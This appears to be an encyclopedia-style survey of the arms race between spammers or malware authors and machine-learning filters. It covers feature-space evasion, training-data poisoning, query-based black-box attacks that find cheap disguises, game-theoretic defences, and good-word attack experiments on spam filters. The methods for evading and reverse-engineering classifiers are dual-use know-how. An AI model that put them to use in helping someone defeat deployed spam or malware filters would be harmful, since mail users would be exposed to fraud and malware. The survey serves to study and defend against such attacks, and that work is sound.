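# Evasion arms races against machine-learning malware and spam classifiers

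## How learned spam and malware filters work and how attackers respond

A spam filter separates unwanted messages from wanted ones, and a malware detector separates malware (malicious software such as viruses, spyware and ransomware) from harmless files. Both once relied on rules and signatures that people wrote and updated by hand. Since the late 1990s, developers have increasingly used machine learning instead. They collect many examples, label each one harmful or harmless, and run an algorithm that finds properties that distinguish the two groups. The resulting program is called a classifier.

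Spammers and malware authors change what they send until it passes the filter, then developers change the filter, and the cycle repeats. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against machine learning, describe this as an arms race and date the first academic work on it to 2004. The practical contest is older. In a review of the field in *Communications of the ACM* in about 2007, the spam researchers Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman trace learned filters at Microsoft Research back to 1997. Spam made up roughly 10% of all mail in 1998 and as much as 80% when they wrote, although only a small fraction of it reached an inbox. It is less clear whether defenders achieved this just by refitting a narrow classifier to fresh examples, or whether a person or program also had to reason about what attackers want and how they adapt.

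### From a message to a score

The first step turns each message or file into a list of numbers. Each number records one feature, meaning a measurable property such as whether the word "free" occurs or how many pages a document has. In a simple and widely used design, the classifier multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Features more common in spam have positive weights, and those more common in ham (legitimate mail) have negative ones. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter treats the message as spam. The table shows a filter with five words, invented weights and a threshold of 4.0. A 1 means the word occurs in the message.

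| Word | Weight | Original spam | "Pills" misspelled | Ham words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | +2.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pills | +2.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| click | +1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| meeting | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| attached | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 5.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Verdict | | spam | passes | passes |

Both alterations work because the score is a sum. Misspelling a spammy word removes its contribution, and adding harmless words offsets the spammy ones without changing the sales pitch. However, a garbled advertisement may sell less, which limits how much a spammer can usefully alter it.

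The weights come from training. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual procedure as a search for the classifier f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the labelled examples, where x stands for an item's features and y for its true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated the classifier is, and λ sets how much that counts, to keep the classifier from memorising accidents of the training set. Early filters were cruder and counted how often each word appeared in spam and in good mail. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, later methods that adjust tens or hundreds of thousands of weights together could halve the amount of spam that got through. SpamBayes, a filter that researchers have studied closely, combines per-word scores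 with a statistical test and has a third label, "unsure".

Files need more preparation than messages. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: building a set of labelled files, extracting features, training the classifier, and running it on users' devices or on a server. Labelling is expensive because it takes specialist knowledge to establish what a program does. Developers can extract features through static analysis, which examines a file without running it. These features include text strings, the permissions an app requests, the functions its code calls, or the raw bytes. Dynamic analysis runs the file, typically in a sandbox (an isolated machine), and records its behaviour, including suspicious function calls and cryptographic operations. Most detectors use static analysis because it is faster and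 safer. Some combine the two, which takes more resources.

### The price of a false alarm

Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and when threats are rare, even a low false positive rate is a serious problem.

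If a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, it will raise 999 false alarms on the 999,000 harmless files. Even if it catches every malicious file, about half of its alarms will be false. If the developers lower the threshold to catch better-disguised malware and the false positive rate rises to 1%, the detector will raise 9,990 false alarms, about ten for every real detection.

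In email, spam can outnumber legitimate messages, but losing a wanted message is much worse than receiving an unwanted advertisement. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman note that operators therefore block a message only when the classifier is nearly certain it is spam. Barreno and colleagues regard a filter with a 10% false positive rate as unusable. This caution helps attackers, because they only have to bring a message's score below a high threshold and don't have to make it look innocent.

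### Evasion, poisoning and what attackers know

Training a classifier on past examples makes sense if future items resemble them. The stationarity assumption is that the training data and the data the classifier meets later come from the same probability distribution. Real data rarely satisfy this assumption for long, because software and correspondence change over time (concept drift), and attackers also break it deliberately. Barreno and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning procedure, training produces a classifier f, and the attacker then chooses the distribution of future items using whatever knowledge of f is available. A low error rate on old mail therefore measures performance against spammers who have not yet reacted to the filter.

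Spammers targeting Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, in 2003 and 2004 were evidently monitoring what worked. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that in 2003, 5% of the spam sent there replaced ordinary letters with numeric codes that a mail program displays as those letters. Legitimate mail seldom does this, so the trick was easy to detect. Spammers gave it up soon after Hotmail and others began detecting it, and its share fell to 0% by 2004. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words apart with invisible formatting marks, a trick with many variants, rose from 7% to 15%.

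Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes. The first is influence. Causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks exploit weaknesses in the trained classifier without affecting its training. The second is the type of security violation. Integrity attacks get harmful items through as false negatives, while availability attacks disrupt legitimate use, usually through false positives. The third is specificity, which ranges from attacks that concern one item (targeted) to attacks that concern a broad class of items (indiscriminate). Combining the two ends of each axis gives eight classes. The table omits specificity because every example in it has a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

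| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | A spammer sends harmless mail containing the words of a future campaign, so that the retrained filter passes the campaign | An attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | A spammer disguises a message until the existing filter passes it | A spammer forges the victim's address on a campaign, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

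Most researchers now call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory integrity attacks "evasion." NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still separates integrity attacks from availability attacks, though in its own terms, and adds a third category, privacy attacks, which extract information about a classifier or its training data.

An attacker can poison a filter that counts single words by getting it to train on harmless decoys that share the spam's vocabulary. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" has nearly the same words as the harmless advice "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter learns that the advice is ham, it becomes more likely to let the pitch through. The filter has to train on the decoys before the campaign begins, and words very strongly associated with spam are hard to make look harmless this way. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993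 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li on how much of the training data such an attack requires. An attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 1%, slightly less than 1% of the examples is enough. The theorem describes a worst case, and the attacks that spammers were known to use against working filters in 2010 were mostly evasion.

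The difficulty of evasion depends partly on what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. An attacker who knows all four has white-box access and can calculate which change lowers the score most. An attacker with partial (gray-box) knowledge can gather similar data, train a substitute classifier and test disguises on it first, because a disguise that defeats one classifier often defeats another. An attacker with black-box access can submit items and observe the response. A score helps this attacker much more than a verdict, because it shows after every small change whether the item is getting closer to the threshold, while a verdict changes only when the item crosses it. Large mail services have found it hard to deny black-box access, since spammers can open accounts there and send themselves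 test messages.

Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker needs some idea of how the detector works. For example, inserting code that never runs may confuse static analysis but has no effect on a detector that uses dynamic analysis. Malware is also harder to alter than text, because the altered file must still run and do its damage. Researchers therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which change only the list of feature values, from problem-space attacks, which change the actual file or message. An attack that succeeds in feature space may fail in practice if no working program has the required values.

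### Defences, from the fewest assumptions to the most

Defenders have several options, listed here from those that assume the least about the attacker to those that assume the most: retraining on new labelled samples, retraining on attacks they generate themselves, relying on features that are hard for attackers to change, building an explicit attacker model, changing attackers' costs outside the classifier, and general reasoning about intent. Most large operators combine these options.

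Defenders can retrain a filter on new samples without a theory of the attacker, provided they have recent labels and expect next week's attacks to look like this week's. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. As spammers learned which words to avoid, a fixed filter was no longer adequate, and by about 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. Malware detectors are similarly retrained on newly confirmed malware. The weakness of this approach is delay. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old, and that spammers had adapted to some new techniques within a week of their deployment. Yet in public trials of old and new learned filters, the age of the mail made no material difference to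 performance. The three researchers could not say whether spam was getting harder to filter or whether spammers were rotating through a stock of tricks without making progress. If spammers were only rotating tricks, frequent retraining might be enough indefinitely, but it would also give attackers a chance to tamper with the training data, which they would not have with a filter that never changes.

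Adversarial retraining tries to remove the delay by training on evasive examples before any attacker has sent one. Developers produce these examples themselves and label them harmful. This is an example of what Biggio and Roli call proactive security, in which the designer models the adversary, simulates an attack, measures its impact, and develops a countermeasure if the impact is large. Simulation can also change which classifier a developer prefers, because the one that is more accurate on unaltered items may lose accuracy faster as attacks get stronger. But developers can only simulate attacks they have thought of. NIST cautions that mitigations for attacks on machine learning tend to be empirical and lack formal guarantees, and that new attack techniques may defeat them.

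Another approach looks for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the harmful function. An early example is *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), an essay that inspired the design of SpamBayes. Graham argued that spammers can circumvent any other barrier but have to deliver their message, so software that recognises the message should stop them. But spammers did not have to deliver it as text, and in 2005 they began to put their words inside attached images, which text classifiers could not read. Attackers can also cheaply replace some features that they cannot hide. A sender cannot hide its network address, for example, but spammers could rent infected home computers, each with its own address, and at least one supplier charged only $3 per machine per month. Similar doubts apply to malware detection. Many recent defences rely on certain features based on function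 calls being robust, and He and colleagues report that newer attacks have broken these defences.

An explicit attacker model is a built-in description of what attackers want, what they lose by making each change and how they will respond. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues built an early version in 2004. According to Barreno and colleagues, this classifier raises its estimate that an innocent-looking message is malicious, because the message may be an attacker's best disguise. The method relies on the attacker responding optimally to the original classifier and not anticipating the modified one. If an attacker changes nothing, the modified classifier misclassifies some messages that the original classified correctly. Barreno and colleagues see this as a general trade-off, in which protection against the worst case usually reduces average performance.

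Defenders can also make attacks less profitable without changing the classifier. They can demand a small payment or a time-consuming computation for each message, verify the sender's domain, or cut off feedback, for example by suppressing the bounce messages that spammers use to learn what was delivered. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman were sceptical about requiring payments or computations for incoming mail, because these measures work only if nearly everyone adopts them, and nobody wants to adopt them before then. They reported more success in stopping spammers from abusing a provider's own outgoing mail. Spammers also adapted to domain verification by registering new domains. When Microsoft introduced SenderID, which confirms that a message comes from the domain it names, spammers initially used it more than legitimate senders did.

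The most demanding option is to judge each item by what its sender is trying to do. The definition of spam provides a good argument for this. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, defines spam as information crafted for delivery to many recipients in spite of their wishes, and points out that this definition depends on the intent of both sender and recipient. A list of words can't capture that intent. Graham observed that a person hired to read someone's mail would have little trouble discarding the spam, and such a person would presumably recognise a fraudulent invoice even if every word in it were new. This approach assumes that the message contains enough evidence for a reader to recognise the sender's intent, which is doubtful when a fraudster closely imitates ordinary business mail.

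### Modelling by people and modelling by software

"Modelling the attacker" can mean quite different things. Hotmail's researchers did the modelling themselves when they noticed the numeric-code trick and worked out how to detect it. The filter they improved was still a classifier with no representation of an opponent. People also do the modelling in adversarial retraining and conserved features, at least as developers usually practise them, because engineers imagine the attack and then give the software extra examples or a different list of features. In Dalvi's design, the program calculates the attacker's best response, but people specify the goals and costs it uses. Only a system that inferred an unfamiliar sender's aims from the message would do all the modelling itself. A practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether people or the program would have to detect a change in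 attackers' goals.

The distinction matters for a wider debate about whether competition pushes narrow AI systems towards general reasoning. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that it need not, since optimising a system for a bounded task tends to remove abilities the task does not require, much as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. He concedes that some bounded tasks, such as translation, may need broad knowledge of the human world. *Comments on CAIS* replies that many complex tasks do not divide neatly and that services needing similar faculties would be more efficient as one system. Research on competing AI agents gives this some support. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) contends that competition and cooperation generate strategic dynamics that a solitary learner would lack, although *A social path to human-like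 artificial intelligence* (2024) concludes that arms races alone produce limited innovation. On spam itself, Techdirt's *Small Step For Spam, Giant Leap For AI* suggested that the battle over filters could advance AI because spam is a sort of Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for a person). Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* quoted some garbled comment spam and remarked that the program responsible would have earned a pitying C in an undergraduate AI class twenty years earlier. Crude spam is weak evidence either way, since a spammer has no reason to improve bad prose while it still gets through.

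## What mathematical models say about evading a filter

Theorists usually assume that a spammer has an ideal message and that each change to it has a drawback, such as a weaker sales pitch or extra work. The spammer looks for changes that get the message through while keeping the total drawbacks as small as possible. The models differ mainly in what the spammer knows about the filter, and in whether the filter's designers allow for the spammer's response when they train it.

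### The cheapest disguise

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores 5 or more, and a spammer's message scores 7. The spammer can add innocent words, each of which subtracts 1 from the score and costs 1. The message also contains a word worth 3 points, which the spammer can replace with a neutral word at a cost of 2. Let a be the number of added words, and let r be 1 if the spammer replaces the suspicious word and 0 otherwise. The problem is to minimise

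a + 2r, subject to 7 − a − 3r < 5

| Change | Cost | Score | Score if innocent words earn no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 (blocked) | 7 (blocked) |
| Add two innocent words | 2 | 5 (blocked) | 7 (blocked) |
| Replace the suspicious word | 2 | 4 (passes) | 4 (passes) |
| Add three innocent words | 3 | 4 (passes) | 7 (blocked) |

The lowest-cost evasion is to replace the word, at a cost of 2. If the developers respond by no longer counting innocent words in a message's favor, replacing the word is still the best option, because this spammer was not relying on adding innocent words. The change also makes the filter stricter on legitimate messages that contain one suspicious word among many innocent ones.

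The new rule would have helped if replacing the word had cost 4. Before the rule, the spammer would have added three words for 3, and the rule would have raised the cost of evasion to 4. A spammer who earns 3.5 from a delivered message would then give up, while one who earns 10 would still pay. To choose a good defence, the developers therefore need to know the spammer's costs and earnings as well as the filter's weights.

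### A game between a spammer and a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) built these costs into the filter. At the time, people repaired filters by hand whenever spammers learned to beat them, and the researchers wanted to automate part of that work. They argued that methods for handling concept drift were not enough, because those methods allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

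The game has two players, an adversary and a classifier. The adversary gains a fixed amount when a spam message passes and loses some for each feature it changes. The classifier gains when it labels a message correctly and loses when it doesn't, and it loses much more for blocking legitimate mail than for missing spam. The adversary can alter only spam. Each player knows the other's gains and losses, and the adversary also knows everything about the original filter.

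That filter uses naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ham and adds up the scores. The adversary therefore faces the same problem as in the worked example, with thousands of words instead of a few. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But rounding the scores to whole numbers lets a computer find a nearly exact answer in half a second or less per message. The adversary then makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

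The classifier responds by recalculating how likely spammers are to send each message it might see. For a message x′, the new probability is

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) · P(x′ | spam)

The sum runs over every other spam message x that the adversary would turn into x′. I(x′) is 1 if the adversary would send x′ unchanged, either because it already passes or because no disguise is worth making, and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, the message with the neutral substitute scores only 4 but becomes more suspicious, because it is the best disguise for a message that scores 7. The undisguised message becomes less suspicious, because a rational spammer would have changed it. Such a filter can therefore do worse than an ordinary one against spammers who change nothing.

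Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered. In one version, the spammer lost 1 point for each added word, so adding about 20 words cancelled the gain. In another, the loss depended on the length of the added words. In a third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, losing 1 point per replacement. The table gives the number of spam messages the filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message.

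| Spammer's options | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Add words, 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter missed only as many spam messages as had been missed before the attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. Synonyms were harder to counter. These results are close to the best the method could achieve, because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's designers had assumed.

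The researchers also ran the game for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained an imitation of the current filter on the filter's classifications and found the disguise that worked best against it. When the spammer could add words, the game never stabilized, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, which then became common in spam and stopped looking innocent. Once the spammer dropped them, they looked innocent again. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman suspected that real spammers rotate through a stock of tricks in this way, and the model produces the same rotation with two simple players that invent no new tactics.

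In the repeated game, an ordinary filter retrained on a round's altered mail, with the adversary-aware filter's verdicts as labels, did about as well as the adversary-aware filter in that round. It did significantly worse once the spammer moved again. In this simulation, the attacker model was therefore useful mainly between a new attack and the next retraining.

Dalvi and colleagues concentrated on one move by each side rather than solving for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing alone. There are too many possible strategies to solve for one. Even a filter that checks for only five words can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 different messages, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to sort those into spam and legitimate mail. They also noted that real opponents do not play optimally.

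### How many test messages an attacker needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter. In their model the attacker has black-box access and sees only verdicts. The attacker knows which features the filter uses and starts with one message that it blocks and one that it passes. The cost of sending a message x is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

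where xᵃ is the attacker's ideal message and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among all the messages that the filter passes. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker can get within a fixed factor of this minimum using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features, for example as n² and not as 2ⁿ.

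An attacker can evade a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, at close to the minimum cost. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to that minimum as desired. The best strategy is to change only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. The attacker can estimate the relative weights by seeing how far each feature has to change before the verdict does.

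Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are more difficult. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a message that passes and keeps removing changes, or replacing two changes with one, until the message would no longer pass if either were done again. At that point, no disguise can have fewer than half as many changes, because its most useful change would be worth more than the two least useful changes in the current disguise combined and could replace them.

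Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries. The median attack on a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together during training, changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries. With a list of 23,000 words, attacks could change somewhat fewer words, but the median number of queries rose to 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, and the longest attack took almost 6.5 million. No attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words needed. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a word change that affected the classification.

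Real filters may be easier to evade than these two. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so low that about 10% of legitimate mail counted as spam, and a filter that blocked less legitimate mail would let disguised messages through with fewer changes. However, a mail provider might well notice 25,000 similar test messages. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, not to save queries, and their separate experiments with innocent-looking words used far fewer queries.

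*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to filters for which either the blocked items or the passed items form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, and so does an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour. Learning the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries, but the attacker needs only one low-cost point that the filter passes. The paper's algorithms find such a point by repeatedly narrowing the range that contains the minimum cost. If the highest possible cost is initially 1,024 times the lowest, seven rounds bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum. The number of queries per round grows polynomially with the number of features.

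*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a more general result by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Bo Li, that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer any classifier a defender can efficiently learn. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence unless the provider also makes queries expensive or easy to notice. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their own queries would make an attacker's intentions easy to infer.

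All the query-counting results described here assume that the filter stays fixed during the attack. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter is still useful after the filter is retrained. An attacker who needs thousands of queries may never catch up if retraining changes the smallest effective disguise often enough, but retraining offers little protection if the same few words remain effective for months.

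### Filters that commit first

Providers must deploy a filter before spammers can respond to it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this sequence as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it before choosing. The provider chooses the filter weights, w, that will work best after the sender has responded. The sender then alters messages to reduce the loss from being blocked, but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the original and the altered message. A parameter ρ sets the size of this penalty.

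In the simplest version, the sender's response lowers every message's score by the same amount:

new score = old score − ‖w‖²/ρ

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The provider prepares for this by training the filter to score known spam higher than an ordinary filter would require. Brückner and Scheffer showed that this version is equivalent to an existing type of support vector machine (a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes) that requires a wider margin on the spam side. In a second version, the sender gains less from further changes once a message passes comfortably. This version did best of the three they built.

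They tested the game-trained filter on four collections of real email, three of which covered several years. They trained each filter on 400 messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, then tested it on all the later mail in chronological order. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. The game-trained filter was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 of 80 comparisons (20 per collection) and significantly worse in 6. Against logistic regression, another standard linear method, it was better in 57 and worse in 5.

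The gain was small on the fourth collection, probably because it covered only about three months and the mail had little time to change. The gain also shrank as the number of training messages rose from 50 to 3,200. None of the filters was retrained during the test, so the results show that a game-trained filter performs better over time than an ordinary filter that is also left unchanged, but not that it beats one its operators keep up to date. The spam was real, but its senders had been reacting to other filters and had never encountered this one.

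Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied a version of the game in which both sides move at once. They measured how much filter performance the provider loses if it prepares for an attack that does not happen. The table gives F-measures for logistic regression on mail from an email provider.

| Sender's behaviour | Ordinary training | Game-based training |
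|---|---|---|
| Does not adapt | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| Adapts as the game predicts | 0.912 | 0.925 |

Game-based training gave almost the same result whether or not the sender adapted. It helped only when the sender did adapt, and here it lost more against a passive sender than it gained against an adaptive one. A provider would need some idea of how often senders adapt before choosing it.

It also took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. Later researchers looked for other ways to solve such games. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can handle yes-or-no choices. Repeated retraining on generated attacks can approximate a solution.

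### Why no program can detect every virus

All these models concern filters that make some mistakes. An older paper, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), showed that perfect defence against viruses, which it defined as programs that infect other programs, is infeasible in large classes of computer systems.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* presents, as a few lines of code, a proof by contradiction that no detector can always decide correctly whether a program is a virus. Suppose a detector D could. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing. If D classifies it as harmless, the program infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

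Practical detectors may still perform well despite this result. The proof shows that every detector misjudges at least one possible program, but not how common such programs are among those people actually run. It also rules out only detectors that produce neither false positives nor false negatives. A detector could catch every virus by flagging every program, which would make it useless, or, more sensibly, by flagging any program whose behaviour it cannot determine and accepting some false positives. Spam filters and malware classifiers never offered certainty, so how hard they are to evade matters more than whether evasion is possible.

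### What the models assume about attackers

To set the penalty for changing a message, a modeller has to know the attacker's costs, which are hard to observe. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs, although they thought rough guesses were more realistic. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ by testing which value worked best on recent mail. The value made almost no difference there but mattered much more on later mail. Because they could not estimate ρ reliably in advance, they used fixed values that had worked reasonably well in their trials. In the leader-and-follower game, raising ρ from 4 to 1,024 cut the predicted number of words added to each spam message from 14.6 to 0.8. A provider that guesses badly could therefore prepare for far more or far less rewriting than it will face.

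The models also usually have a single attacker. Brückner and Scheffer combined all senders, legitimate and abusive, into one player, so a bulk advertiser who loses little by garbling a message has the same cost parameter as a fraudster whose invoice has to look genuine. Dalvi and colleagues left multiple adversaries for future work. Some models also assume that whatever hurts the defender benefits the attacker equally. Brückner and Scheffer rejected this as too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of a provider's wish to catch spam without blocking real mail.

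The most serious weakness is assuming a fixed set of features, because this excludes changes that adjusting costs cannot represent. A game played over word weights has no move that corresponds to putting the text in an image, so the provider can't anticipate that trick by solving the game. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to intervene regularly, and suggested letting them add new features between rounds.

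Within these limits, the games need only a very small attacker model. Dalvi's experiments define the spammer by the value of a delivered message (20), a penalty for each change (1 per word, for example) and a rule to choose the disguise with the lowest penalty, if that is less than the value of delivery. The leader-and-follower game defines the sender by a formula for the loss from being blocked and the single parameter ρ. Neither program represents what the spammer is selling or what the message means, and neither plans beyond the next move. Both predict a response to the filter only by solving a narrow optimisation problem, and a person would still have to notice if spammers' goals changed.

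## Experiments on spam filters: added words and poisoned training mail

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, the spammer knew every weight in the filter and therefore which innocent words to add. Real spammers have to guess, and Graham (2002) argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that they would guess badly because the most innocent words differ for each recipient. Researchers and filter developers tested this claim over the next few years. Some also studied the risk that a filter retrained on padded spam would start to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

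### Guessing a recipient's innocent words

Graham wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail. The filter gives every word a spam probability: the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains it. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones, its probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006) = 0.971. For a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

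p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

In this formula, a word at 0.01 exactly cancels a word at 0.99. Neutral words such as "onion" achieve nothing, however many the spammer adds, because more telling words fill the fifteen places. The spammer needs words that are common in the recipient's mail and rare in spam, such as friends' names or technical terms from work. Graham described one spam message that passed his filter because it happened to mention Perl, Python and the name Morris. He wrote about programming languages and had a friend called Morris. A spammer who knew those words could have repeated the trick, so the argument depended on bulk senders being unable to learn them.

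In 2004 the developer of POPFile, an open-source spam filter, tested two attacks on it. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that the first, which added random words to spam, got only 0.04% of the altered messages through. The second attack used feedback. Each message contained a remote image that revealed whether it had arrived, and a second learned filter identified which added words were associated with delivery. After 10,000 messages to one user, this produced a short list of words that could get spam delivered.

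The list included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A mailing-list post from February 2004, *spam classification breaker*, suggested that the user may have stayed at a Marriott hotel in Berkshire for a conference. The words were therefore personal, as Graham had predicted, but an attacker with feedback could still discover them. Finding them took 10,000 messages per recipient, however, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images prevents the feedback.

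### Personal mail and public mail

Another experiment from 2004 seemed to show that spammers needed no feedback. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions with 50 common English words added as "unsure", and passed 943 as ham when 100 were added. Random dictionary words were much less effective, and adding 200 of them got only 269 versions through as ham.

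SpamBayes developers discussed this result on their mailing list, in a thread called *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Pitt (2004) pointed out that the test message had lost almost all its headers, which normally record a message's route and give the filter much of its evidence. He also doubted that public mail resembled any one user's mail. Epler (2004) looked up 100 common English words in his own SpamBayes database and found that some were very spammy and few were more than slightly innocent. Meyer (2004), who objected that Wittel and Wu had removed spammy words from their list of common words, reran the experiment with two sets of training mail. The table shows what happened to 1,000 versions of the message with 100 common words added.

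| Experiment and training mail | Spam | Unsure | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittel and Wu, public collections | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| Meyer, public collections | 0 | 219 | 781 |
| Meyer, his own mail | 505 | 495 | 0 |

Meyer confirmed the attack on public mail, but no version passed as ham at any length on his own mail. Almost half of the versions with 100 added words became "unsure", as did 903 of those with 300. Users who read their "unsure" folder would still see those messages. When Meyer trained the filter mainly on its errors and unsure cases, it labelled 780 of the 1,000 versions with 100 words as spam. His own-mail test used one person's mailbox and one spam message, but it supports Graham's argument, which Graham meant for filters trained for individuals. Large mail services often train one filter for everybody, and an attacker who learns its good words can use them against millions of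 people.

### Good words against a shared filter

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, tested such shared filters, again using Hotmail messages. In a good-word attack, the spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. The table gives the best result for each way of choosing the words, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

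| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Any good words found by testing the filter | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already adding them. But a spammer could find effective words without feedback by comparing public samples of spam with news articles or old newsgroup posts. Feedback further reduced the number of words needed, but getting it required sending test messages. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for delivering 10 million advertisements, although even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

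The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool once the spammer could test it. At the same false positive rate, it missed 31% less spam, but it relied more heavily on a few words. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of the score reduction that a typical blocked message needed, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. It was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes, and they expected an even stronger penalty to make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

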